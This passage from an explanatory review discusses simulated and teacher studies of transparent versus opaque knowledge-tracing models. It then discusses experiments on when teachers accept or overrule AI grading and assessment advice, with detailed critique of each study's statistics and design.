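The simulated students follow a version of the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Elo predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Here the student's ability θ takes the place of one rating and the task's difficulty b takes the place of the other, while a slope a sets how sharply the difference counts:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

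Every student starts with an ability of 0 in two skills and reaches mastery when both exceed 1.5. There are four tasks.

| Task | Skills it trains | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Skill 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Both | 0 |
| 4 | Both | 1 |

For tasks 3 and 4, the simulation works out the chance of success in each of the two skills and multiplies them. It then draws a right or wrong answer at random, with the product as the probability of a right answer.

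In chess a loss lowers a player's rating, because the rating is an estimate and the loss is evidence of weakness. In this simulation the number is the student's actual ability, and the researchers assumed that nobody forgets anything within one session. A wrong answer therefore raises ability too, by half as much as a right one. For each skill that the task trains:

after a right answer: new θ = θ + (1 − P)

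after a wrong answer: new θ = θ + 0.5(1 − P)

Students thus learn most from tasks that are hard for them, even when they fail.

Khalid and colleagues chose Elo partly so that no tracing model would have an advantage from resembling the simulated students, but PFA may have had one anyway. If both its weights are positive, PFA also adds to ability after every answer, right or wrong. The researchers gave it an extra difficulty parameter to suit the scenario, which BKT did not have. In the test, PFA predicted 81.0% of answers correctly, compared with 71.9% for DKT and 70.4% for BKT.

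The difficulty parameter alone could account for much of that lead. Extra information explained a similar gap when Padi and colleagues compared their decision-tree model with deep tracing models on ASSISTments data from 2012. The tree model reached an AUC of 0.777 with all its features, but only 0.697 when given the same information as the deep models, which scored 0.700.

### When a program makes the decisions

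The researchers first simulated 500 students working on randomly chosen tasks and trained the three models on their answers. They then simulated 1,000 new students per model. Before each task, the program calculated the student's expected gain in ability from each of the four options and chose the task with the highest expected gain. To calculate this, it multiplied the model's estimated gain after a right answer by the chance of a right answer, did the same for a wrong answer, and added the two.

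With PFA the calculation is short, because a right answer adds γ to the estimate and a wrong one adds ρ. For each skill the expected gain is:

P × γ + (1 − P) × ρ

With BKT, the gain is the expected rise in the probability of mastery. The published formula omits BKT's learning step, which makes the expected gain on any single-skill task exactly zero, because the possible rise after a right answer and the possible fall after a wrong one cancel out. The program presumably includes the step, in which case each skill contributes (1 − L)T, where L is the current mastery estimate and T is the learning probability, and tasks that train both skills have a higher expected gain than tasks that train only one.

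DKT does not estimate ability, so the researchers needed another way to calculate the gain. For each task, the program fed DKT a hypothetical right answer and a wrong one, recorded how the predictions for all four tasks changed, and used the expected total change as the gain.

The transparent models did far better under these rules. The median student reached mastery after 6 tasks with BKT and PFA, which is about the best possible, and after 14 with DKT. With BKT and PFA, the program never stopped before the student had reached mastery. It usually stopped after 6 to 8 tasks with BKT and consistently after 9 with PFA. This regularity suggests PFA had learned nearly equal weights for right and wrong answers, so its predictions depended mainly on the number of attempts. With DKT, the program stopped too early in 24% of runs. In most runs, DKT's predictions never rose high enough for the program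 to stop, and the researchers had to end the session after 30 tasks.

A median of 14 tasks is worse than picking tasks at random, which would bring a typical student to mastery in about eight, by a rough calculation from the Elo formulas. DKT's predictions were slightly more accurate than BKT's, so poor prediction cannot fully explain this result. The substitute rule for choosing tasks must have led the program to keep assigning tasks that taught the student little.

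The endless sessions may also be due to the stopping rule. For PFA, the estimates for both skills had to exceed 1.5. For BKT and DKT, the predicted success on every task had to reach the level that corresponds to an ability of 1.5 in a logistic model. Khalid and colleagues do not give the task difficulty that this conversion assumes. If it is zero, the threshold is a success probability of about 82% on every task. With a slope of 1, a student who has just reached mastery in both skills has only a 39% chance of success on task 4, so teaching would continue long after mastery if the model were perfectly accurate. BKT could pass the same threshold sooner because it does not account for the tasks' difficulty.

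The small training set may also have hurt DKT's performance. The simulation compares three combinations of a model, a rule for choosing tasks and a rule for stopping. It shows that a program benefits from an explicit ability estimate, because without one somebody has to invent substitutes, which may be bad. It can't show whether people benefit from being able to read a model, because the program doesn't need to understand the model it uses.

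### When teachers make the decisions

For the second study, the researchers recruited twelve teaching staff at an interdisciplinary research institute of a central European university. All had taught for at least six months, and none knew anything about knowledge tracing. They taught camels to travel in space, a deliberately absurd subject chosen so that they could not draw on experience of how people learn a real one.

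At each step the teacher either clicked on one of the four tasks or ended the session. The screen showed which skills each task trained, the student's past right and wrong answers, and the model's predicted chance of success on each task. The BKT and PFA screens also showed a graph of the ability estimates, which was the only difference from the DKT screen.

Each teacher taught nine students, three with each model, without knowing which model was running. The researchers used all six possible orders of the models. The teachers filled in the SUS and TOAST questionnaires after finishing with each model. They typically spent just under 7.5 seconds on a decision and gave each student 12 to 14 tasks, so their ratings of a model reflect about five minutes of use.

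| | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: median tasks to mastery | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Program: stopped before mastery | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Teachers: median tasks to mastery | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Teachers: median tasks before stopping | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Teachers: stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Teachers: usability (SUS) | about 60 | about 60 | about 50 |

Teachers using DKT, the opaque model, brought students to mastery in half as many tasks as the program did, and they rarely stopped too early. They must have relied on other information, most likely the list of skills that each task trained and the student's record. With the transparent models, BKT and PFA, teachers took one or two more tasks than the program. As a result, the large difference between the models disappeared when teachers chose the tasks.

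Contrary to the prediction, students reached mastery slightly sooner with DKT than with BKT, and Khalid and colleagues report a one-sided p ≈ 0.047 for this comparison. PFA and DKT did not differ significantly. Teachers stopped two tasks earlier with BKT and PFA than with DKT, but this difference was not significant either. Stopping earlier saves unnecessary practice if students are ready, but with BKT some were not. A graph may have made teachers more willing to stop, whether or not students were ready.

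Teachers took significantly longer to decide with BKT and PFA than with DKT (p < 0.05 for each), but the differences were small. They do not seem to have studied the graphs for long.

#### What the ratings measured

The transparent models scored about 10 points higher than DKT on the SUS usability questionnaire, the same as moving four of the ten answers by one step each. Khalid and colleagues report a significant difference only for BKT (p < 0.05). Even the higher scores are below the usual average of 68, and the researchers suspect that some teachers had trouble reading the screen.

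On TOAST, BKT scored significantly higher than DKT for understanding (p < 0.01), with an effect size of 0.84 standard deviations, but not for performance. PFA scored higher than DKT on both subscales (p < 0.05), with effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.81, presumably for understanding and performance in that order. The paper concludes that teachers trusted the interpretable models more. This is a fair summary of the PFA results, but the BKT results show only that teachers felt they understood the system better.

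PFA was also the most accurate model by nine percentage points, while BKT and DKT were about equally accurate. The scores are consistent with the graph making teachers feel they understood the system and accuracy persuading them that it worked. But few teachers probably noticed the difference in accuracy, because each saw only about 36 answers with each model, and nine percentage points amount to about three more correct predictions. The shape of the graph could also have impressed them, since PFA's curve rises steadily when both weights are positive, while BKT's falls after most wrong answers.

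### Why the hardest task was the best choice

Teachers chose task 4 much more often with DKT than with the other two models, and this explains why their students did slightly better. Khalid and colleagues give a formula for the true expected gain, which has the same form as the program's calculation but uses the student's real ability. They do not state the slope a. With a slope of 1 and a new student whose ability is 0 in both skills, the formula gives these values:

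| Task | Chance of success | Gain if right | Gain if wrong | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

For task 4, the chance of success in each skill is 0.27, so the chance of getting the whole task right is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07. The student gains 0.73 in each skill after a right answer and 0.37 in each after a wrong one. The expected total gain is therefore 0.07 × 1.46 + 0.93 × 0.73, or about 0.78. Task 4 remains the best first choice for any positive slope.

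The best choice was thus a task that a new student would fail 93% of the time. Under these rules, a student could reach mastery without ever answering correctly. Six wrong answers in a row on task 4 raise ability in both skills from 0 to 0.37, 0.69, 0.98, 1.23, 1.45 and 1.65, past the mastery threshold of 1.5. A real teacher who saw six failures in a row would switch to an easier task, which would probably be the right decision.

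The simulation therefore penalised the sensible habit of skipping tasks that a learner is almost certain to get wrong. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) offers some support for a milder version of the simulation's lesson. It used two sets of real student data to build simulated learners who choose their own tasks, and those who avoided risk practised inefficiently with both sets. But this result also comes from a simulation, and the paper presents its method as a way to decide what to test in classrooms.

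Task choice could also make only a limited difference. By the same formulas, a typical student needs about five tasks to reach mastery doing only task 4, about seven doing only task 3, and eight or nine alternating between tasks 1 and 2. The teachers' medians of 7 and 8 are close to the slow end of this range, but even a graph that led to perfect choices could have saved only two or three tasks per student. Luck alone can change a student's total by that much, so the effect would be hard to detect with twelve teachers.

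### Possible reasons why the graph did not help

Khalid and colleagues suggest that the graphs may have overloaded the teachers, won too much of their trust, or confused them.

Overload is the least supported explanation. Teachers found the screens with graphs easier to use, as the researchers point out, and took hardly any longer to decide. The ratings do not rule overload out, since a graph can distract even people who like it, but the results can be explained without overload.

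Over-trust could explain why teachers stopped too early with BKT. The researchers observed that BKT's graph tended to be too optimistic. A few right answers can bring BKT's mastery probability close to 1 while the simulated student's ability is still rising gradually towards 1.5. The program avoided early stops with the same model because it waited for high predicted success on all four tasks, whereas a teacher who looked mainly at the curve would have stopped sooner.

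The trust ratings fit this account less well. PFA was the model teachers rated significantly above DKT for performance, yet they stopped too early in only 5% of PFA runs. If the early stops were not due to chance, the quality of BKT's graph probably mattered more than teachers' trust in the model.

Khalid and colleagues raise two objections of their own to the over-trust explanation. Over-trust does not explain teachers' choice of tasks, and if teachers had over-trusted DKT, they should have made even worse choices with it than with the other models, as the program did. The second objection is weak because teachers could not have followed the program's rule, however much they trusted DKT. The program chose tasks by calculating how DKT's four predictions would change after each possible answer, but the teachers saw only the current predictions.

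Of the possible explanations, misreading best fits the teachers' choice of tasks. With BKT and PFA, teachers more often chose tasks 1 and 2, which train one skill each. Teachers who see a graph with a separate ability estimate for each skill may choose a task that trains only the weaker one. Teachers who saw no graph had less reason to treat the skills separately and could pick a task that trained both.

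But a teacher who understood the graph perfectly might still decide to improve the weaker skill first, which is a reasonable plan in most subjects but inefficient in this simulation. A clearer display or some training should improve teachers' choices if they misread the graphs, but not if they read them correctly and drew a sensible conclusion. The interface recorded every choice along with the estimates at the time, so the researchers could check whether teachers tended to choose the task for the weaker skill, but the paper reports only how often teachers chose each task at each step.

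Khalid and colleagues do not discuss another possible reason for the result with BKT: it had no information about the difficulty of tasks. For a task that trains two skills, BKT used the lower of the two skills' success probabilities. Tasks 3 and 4 train the same two skills, so their predicted chances of success must have been identical throughout. A teacher using BKT could not have known from the predictions that task 4 was harder than task 3, or that it taught more. DKT makes a separate prediction for each task and could learn the difference from the training data. Some of DKT's advantage over BKT may therefore come from better information about the tasks rather than from the graph. This explanation does not work for PFA, which had a difficulty parameter, yet teachers using it still chose task 4 less often.

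### How strong the evidence is

Twelve teachers produced the 36 runs for each model. A teacher who is cautious with one student is likely to be cautious with all three, so the runs are not independent. If each teacher's three results correlated at 0.3, for example, the 36 runs would contain about as much information as 22 or 23 independent ones.

The early-stop rates of 16%, 5% and 3% correspond to only about six, two and one of the 36 runs per model. Even if the runs were independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11 for six early stops against one and about 0.26 for six against two. Two teachers who stopped early with all three of their BKT students could account for all six.

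The evidence that students reached mastery sooner with DKT than with BKT is also weak. The p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction. Researchers should choose that direction beforehand, and the prediction here was the opposite. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The researchers also used Welch's t-test, which assumes two independent groups, although the same twelve teachers used both models. Some runs ended before the student reached mastery, so they have no number of tasks to compare. Leaving them out would have removed more runs from BKT than from DKT, probably those of slower learners, and made BKT look better than it was.

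Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. The paper covers six outcomes: tasks to mastery, tasks before stopping, decision time, usability, and TOAST's two subscales. Comparing each transparent model with DKT on all six takes twelve tests. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by twelve, requires a p-value below about 0.004. The paper reports most of its results only as p < 0.05 and the strongest as p < 0.01, so readers can't tell whether any would pass.

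However, chance alone should produce fewer than one significant result in twelve, and the study found seven. Six of these concern ratings and decision times, and all six were higher for the transparent models. The exact effect sizes are unreliable with so few people, but it is fairly safe to conclude that these teachers liked the version with a graph more and felt they understood it better. It is less certain that they also trusted it more, since only PFA's performance score supports that.

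The study provides no evidence that teachers decide better with transparent models, or that the graph made their decisions worse. With twelve people each trying both versions, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The difference between the teachers and the program is much harder to attribute to chance. With DKT, the program needed a median of 14 tasks and the teachers needed 7. The program often failed to stop, and it stopped too early in about a quarter of runs, while the teachers stopped too early about once in 36. So a model that works badly when a program follows it mechanically can do little harm when a teacher has other information and is free to use it. It is uncertain how far this applies to schools. Khalid and colleagues note that their participants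 were university teachers with relatively little experience, and that real teachers know much more about their students and have many more options than four tasks.

### Publication and later work

A workshop at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education accepted the study in July 2025 (AIED, *Accepted Papers*, 2025). According to AIED's *Call for Papers* (2025), at least three reviewers assessed each submission without knowing who had written it. The study does not appear to have been replicated by the end of 2026.

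The closest follow-up, *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, is by two of the same researchers. Twelve people with university teaching experience saw PFA estimates for simulated students in three versions: without explanations, with explanations and recommendations by human teachers, and with explanations and recommendations by a language model. TOAST's understanding score hardly differed between the versions, but the performance score was 0.96 standard deviations higher with the language model's text than with the human teachers' text. Since PFA produced the estimates in every version, better estimates cannot explain the difference. Teachers' opinions of how well a system performs evidently depend on its presentation too, which makes it harder to attribute PFA's high performance score in the earlier experiment to its accuracy. The participants rated what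 they saw but made no teaching decisions, so the follow-up does not show whether explanations would have improved the choice of tasks.

The group also has a system that could support a test with real learners. In *SCRIPT*, Deriyeva, Dannath and Paaßen (2025) describe a Python tutoring program at Bielefeld University that can randomly assign users different student models. They plan to add a dashboard that shows users the model's findings, and to compare methods of choosing tasks by testing students before and after a semester. The program would choose the tasks, so the experiment would measure effects on learning but not how teachers use the model's estimates.

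## Experiments on when teachers follow or overrule AI advice

Khalid and colleagues gave teachers predictions to consult rather than recommendations to accept or reject, so their experiment could not measure reliance directly. Four later experiments come closer to doing so. In three, researchers varied the explanation that came with an AI's judgement. In the fourth, they showed teachers the same wrong grade and varied whether it came from an AI or a colleague. Only one experiment concerns estimates of mastery. The others concern grading and the evaluation of tutors, where researchers can establish the right answer and count how often people accept wrong advice.

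### Explaining a mastery estimate

*Beyond Scores* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of seven mathematics and technology teachers in China with 3 to 32 years of experience. All seven wanted to know the reasons for an AI's assessment of a student, but the interviewers had asked about this directly, and few people would say no. Six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own. The teachers' account of how they judge students without software is more informative. Besides checking whether answers were right, all seven considered how hard the questions were, and six looked for wrong answers that matched a typical misconception, neither of which a bare mastery score shows.

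The researchers then built XIA, a program that estimates mastery from test answers and explains its estimates. It uses a neural network called NeuralCD. For each skill, the network subtracts the question's difficulty from the student's mastery and multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination, or how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Further layers turn the results into the student's chance of answering correctly. Teachers can read the mastery estimates but can't interpret these layers.

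One of XIA's two kinds of explanation, the contrastive explanation, shows how the estimate of a student's mastery would change if the student had answered differently. In the paper's example, a student who gets question 1 right and questions 2 and 3 wrong has an estimated mastery of 40%. If the student had got only question 2 right, the estimate would be 34%, so question 1 counts for more than question 2. The program calculates the 34% by refitting the student's mastery to the altered answers. Kim and colleagues call this type of explanation "counterfactual".

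A counterfactual explanation in XIA works in the other direction, from mastery to answers. If the program estimates mastery at 52% and the teacher thinks 34% is more accurate, the teacher can enter 34% and see which answers the model would predict. In the example, it predicts three wrong answers.

This display can mislead because it shows only the most likely set of answers. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of success on each of three questions. The most likely result is three wrong answers, but the chance of that is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the student would usually get at least one right. In the contrastive example, the model gave 34% to a student with one right answer. One participant in the later experiment had put a student's mastery at 30%, saw that XIA predicted all wrong answers for such a student, and began to doubt the 30%, perhaps without good reason.

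#### The experiment with trainee teachers

Wei and colleagues tested XIA with 21 trainee teachers, who averaged about half a year of classroom experience, and randomly assigned them to three groups of seven. All participants first estimated students' mastery without help, using the students' answers to high-school mathematics questions. They then had a short lesson on item response theory and tried out the whole of XIA, including the explanations. Finally, one group judged new students without the tool, one used statistics such as question difficulty and common errors, and one used the statistics and both kinds of explanation.

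The researchers measured error as the average distance between a participant's estimate and a reference value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | No tool | Statistics | Statistics and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
| Error after | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| Change | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.063 |
| p-value of the change | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.009 |

In the group with explanations, error fell from about 16 percentage points to about 10, and this was the only group whose improvement was significant. But the other groups improved too, and no difference in improvement between groups was significant, so the study does not establish that explanations helped. The published p-value for the comparison between the group with explanations and the group with no tool is 0.46. The figures for the separate groups imply a value nearer 0.1, so two rows of the paper's table may have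 been swapped, but neither value is significant. With seven people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a single session.

The fall in error is partly a measure of agreement with the model. Because the students were real, Wei and colleagues had to estimate the reference values, and they did so with NeuralCD, the type of model that XIA displays, using more data (about 25 answers per student and skill). A participant who moved towards the model's way of judging would therefore score as more accurate even where the model was wrong about the student. The researchers checked that students with higher estimates had also answered more questions correctly, but this was to be expected because the model had calculated the estimates from those answers.

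All three groups also learned some measurement theory and saw the explanations during the demonstration. The control group may therefore have learned from the explanations too, which makes the comparison conservative. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the explanations from those of the lesson and practice, or the effect of one kind of explanation from the other. They also did not report how often participants accepted or rejected an estimate, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped participants recognise a bad one.

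### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how often people accepted right and wrong AI advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if it named something specific the student had done and credited effort over talent, so "good job" did not qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers beforehand.

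Every participant completed a short training module and then judged 20 examples in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI. In the others they saw a verdict from GPT-4 alone, with written reasons, with the relevant words of the praise highlighted, or with both reasons and highlighting. The researchers selected the examples so that the AI was right in 16 of the 20.

| | No AI | Verdict only | With reasons | With highlighting | With both |
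|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| Correct, non-tutors | 71.4% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong, tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong, non-tutors | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Errors when the AI was right, tutors | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Errors when the AI was right, non-tutors | 22.3% | 13.4% | 11.5% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
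| Seconds per example, tutors | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Seconds per example, non-tutors | 7.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 12.1 |

Chen and colleagues count every error on wrong advice as over-reliance and every error on right advice as under-reliance. These rates need a baseline, because people make errors without AI too. In the column without AI, participants still got about half of the AI's four hard cases wrong, so the AI cannot have caused all of the 66% or 75% in the next column. Among tutors, seeing the verdict added about 14 percentage points to the error rate on those cases, and adding written reasons added another 9.

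Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced under-reliance (p = 0.004 and about 9% of the relevant variance for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and each added several seconds to a task that took about six seconds without explanations.

The two effects of written reasons nearly cancelled out. Per 20 examples, tutors given reasons rejected about 2.5 right verdicts instead of 3.3, but accepted 3.0 wrong ones instead of 2.6, a net gain of less than half an example. There was a gain only because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. Averaged over tutors and non-tutors, and assuming the same rates of acceptance, reasons would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

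Reasons also did not help people tell good advice from bad, and mostly made them agree with the AI. When tutors worked without the AI, their own judgements matched its right verdicts 75% of the time and its wrong ones 52% of the time, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap was 13 points when they could see the verdicts and 9 when they could also see reasons. For non-tutors, it fell from 24 points to 11 and then to 9.

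GPT-4 wrote both the verdicts and the reasons for them, so it produced fluent arguments for its mistakes. A transparent student model might behave differently, since a teacher can check its arithmetic and a wrong parameter stays wrong however well the program words its advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations written by language models than about readable parameters. It also tested only one narrow task, and the researchers made sure that the AI's first five verdicts in each condition were right so that participants would not lose confidence in it. A teacher who saw an early mistake might have been harder to persuade.

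### Steps, summaries and confidence labels

Explanations did more to keep teachers from overruling correct advice in an experiment by Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*. It involved 14 primary mathematics teachers with an average of 12 years' experience, and an AI grader that labels each mark as high or low confidence. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, a Singapore education company, and the teachers were staff who might later use the grader.

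The researchers compared step-by-step and summary explanations of a mark. In one example, a student calculates the difference between two people's monthly savings as 100 but leaves out the dollar sign, and the AI gives three marks out of four. The step-by-step explanation lists the mark for each stage of the calculation, together with the marking scheme. The summary gives the same reason for the mark in a couple of sentences.

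Each teacher marked 16 answers with each version and had 15 minutes for each set. For every answer, the teacher chose whether to mark it alone or to see the AI's mark, confidence label and explanation. A teacher who looked at the AI's mark could then accept or change it. The last two rows of the table cover only cases where the teacher had looked.

| | Steps, high confidence | Steps, low confidence | Summary, high confidence | Summary, low confidence |
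|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on which the teacher accepted the AI's mark | 84% | 48% | 73% | 38% |
| Wrong AI marks changed | 57% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Right AI marks kept | 95% | 86% | 87% | 64% |

Teachers accepted more of the AI's marks with the step-by-step version than with summaries. They changed fewer correct marks, but also slightly fewer wrong ones. Suppose the AI marks 100 answers with high confidence and gets 10 wrong, and that every mark a teacher changes goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With the step-by-step version, about 4 of the AI's errors would remain and the teacher would introduce 4 or 5 new ones, for a total of about 9. With summaries, the total would be about 15, which is more than the 10 errors left if the teacher accepted every mark unread.

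Steps did not necessarily make the teachers better judges of the AI. Under high confidence, they kept 95% of right marks and 43% of wrong ones with steps, a difference of 52 points. With summaries they kept 87% and 36%, a difference of 51. The teachers were about equally good at telling right marks from wrong ones, but accepted more of both when they saw steps. Under low confidence, the difference was 48 points with steps and 33 with summaries, which is better evidence that the steps were useful. Interviews support both the idea that steps improved teachers' judgment and the idea that they made teachers more accepting. One teacher thought a mark was probably right because the AI had used the correct marking scheme, while another checked the student's work because a summary did not make the reason for the mark clear.

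Changing the confidence label from high to low reduced acceptance by about 35 points, while changing the explanation from steps to a summary reduced it by about 10. Disclosing uncertainty may therefore take less effort than explaining each result as a way to influence reliance. The label is only useful if it is accurate, though, and one teacher asked why anyone should believe the confidence of an AI that makes mistakes.

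With 14 teachers, a difference of 7 points in the share of errors caught could easily be due to chance. Teachers also chose which AI marks to look at, so they may have looked at different kinds of answers under the two versions. The experiment compared a long explanation with a short one and had no condition without explanations.

### A visible error that teachers left in place

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the largest of the experiments, surveyed 1,339 teachers across Greece to test whether they correct an obvious mistake. In *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the study, Megalokonomou describes it as a test of the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

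Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that the grade came from an AI, and the other half that it came from a colleague. The suggested grade was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one.

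| | Colleague's grade | AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: suggested 5, fair 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: suggested 5, fair 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. The published 22% increase in that gap is adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, the effect is less than one point on a ten-point scale. It could still matter to a student near a pass mark, or if the same AI graded every piece of work.

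For lenient grades, the difference between the AI and the colleague was not significant. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to an AI only when it grades harshly, and a model combining both versions supports this. But the confidence interval for lenient grades is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

Teachers' grades were on average well over a point from the fair one, regardless of who they were told had suggested the 5. The suggestion may have influenced them, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group graded without a suggestion. It isolates the effect of the source, which is smaller than this error.

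#### What it implies about transparency

The teachers saw no explanation of the suggested grade, and the researchers did not vary how much teachers knew about the AI, so the experiment is not direct evidence for or against transparent models. It does show that people may not use the information needed to catch an error, even when they have it. A teacher could find the fair grade by counting the right answers on the list, which is easier than checking a mastery estimate against its slip and guess probabilities.

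An explanation might still have helped. If the AI had listed the answers it gave credit for, the teacher could have seen at once which one it had missed. But a fluent justification of the 5 might have made the error harder to notice, as the written reasons in *AI Knows Best?* seem to have done.

After grading, the teachers rated how able, fair, well-intentioned and responsible the grader was, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much of the AI's effect on harsh grades passed through each perception. Perceived ability accounted for 73% and responsibility for 47%, but the shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. Understanding accounted for essentially none of the effect. This is weak evidence against transparency, because the screen showed no explanation in either condition and teachers had little to understand.

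The result for ability is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Ability could explain why teachers deferred more to the AI only if they thought it more able than the colleague, yet the paper reports that on average they rated it less able. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit what they had just done.

The survey took about seven minutes, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers who have to defend a grade to a student or parent might check more carefully, though they would also have more grading to do and no list of which answers were right.

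### Do experts rely on AI differently?

Chen and colleagues describe a paradox of expertise, in which non-tutors made better use of the AI than trained tutors did. Averaged over all conditions, non-tutors were correct 74.7% of the time and tutors 71.2%, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Tutors accepted the AI's wrong verdicts less often but rejected more of its correct ones. In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, a 2026 summary of the research, Chen suggests that experts' deep knowledge leads them to overrule an AI that is better at this task.

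The evidence that tutors followed the AI less is fairly good, but expertise may not be the reason. Without the AI, tutors were correct 69.6% of the time and non-tutors 71.4%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage in the task. The groups also differed in average age (22 and 39) and in how the researchers recruited them. The test of whether the AI helped one group more than the other was not significant (p = 0.34).

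Whether their scepticism was a mistake depends on the quality of the advice. Neither group matched the AI's 80% accuracy, so both would have done better by accepting every verdict. (Chen's later summary gives the AI's accuracy as 88%, but that was GPT-4's score on the full set of examples, not on those used in the experiment.) If both groups had kept the same habits with a weaker AI that gave only its verdict, tutors would have overtaken non-tutors once the AI's accuracy fell below about 57%.

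In the Greek study, the AI's extra influence under harsh grades was significant among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points), those under 51 (0.46) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). It was small and not significant among teachers with only a bachelor's degree, older teachers and those less confident with technology. It did not vary significantly with years of teaching. These results do not fit a simple rule that experts resist AI, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they measure how much more teachers defer to an AI than to a colleague, so highly educated teachers could show a larger gap and still follow both less than other teachers do.

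A teacher's familiarity with the question may matter more than general expertise. Teachers in the study by Uma and colleagues said a summary was enough for questions they had marked many times, because they knew the usual answers, but they wanted to see every step for new types of question. If familiarity does matter more, the same teacher could need a full explanation for one student's estimate and none for the next.

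### Decisions and attitudes

Explanations clearly changed decisions in *AI Knows Best?* and probably did in *Smarter Together*. In both, the main change was that people accepted more of the AI's advice. The XIA results could reflect better judgement, chance, or closer agreement with the model. The Greek experiment did not vary explanations. So none of the four studies shows that explanations improve teachers' decisions overall, although the reduction in spoiled marks that Uma and colleagues found would be a real benefit if a larger study confirmed it.

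Teachers' stated attitudes did not predict these decisions well. Uma and colleagues found that teachers rated the summaries slightly higher than the steps for trust and ease of understanding, but accepted more marks with the steps. The Greek teachers were on average somewhat unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5) and doubted that it was ethical (−1.3), but they corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it.

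In the XIA experiment, attitudes changed more clearly than judgements did. On seven-point scales, participants who used the tool reported gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points in how much they reflected on their assessments and regulated their own work, compared with about 0.1 or less for those who did not. The statistics alone, without explanations, produced most of these gains. Adding explanations made a significant difference only on a third scale, which measured beliefs about the purpose and value of assessment. The gain there was 0.68 with explanations and 0.34 without. Participants answered the same kinds of questions twice in one session and could probably guess that the researchers hoped for improvement. Khalid and colleagues similarly found that participants rated the screens with graphs higher but did not choose better tasks with them.

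Some of the difficulty lies in how experiments define a decision. It is easy to count whether a teacher accepts or changes a single mark, but teachers often keep part of the AI's advice and change the rest. Borchers (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 AI-written comments that 117 teachers had edited. Teachers tended to shorten the comments substantially, though their edits varied widely. An experiment that counted only unchanged comments as accepted would record a comment trimmed by half as a rejection, even if the teacher agreed with everything in it.

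### Trials that vary explanation and quality

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025) is a registered trial by the Greek study's researchers that addresses that study's main gap. The researchers plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers and randomly give them no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or the same grade with a one-sentence rationale and some information about the task and marking scheme. For some of the student work, they will also vary whether the suggestion is right, so they can measure whether a rationale helps teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice, or only increases acceptance. The group without AI will provide a baseline for how teachers grade on their own. The registration, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

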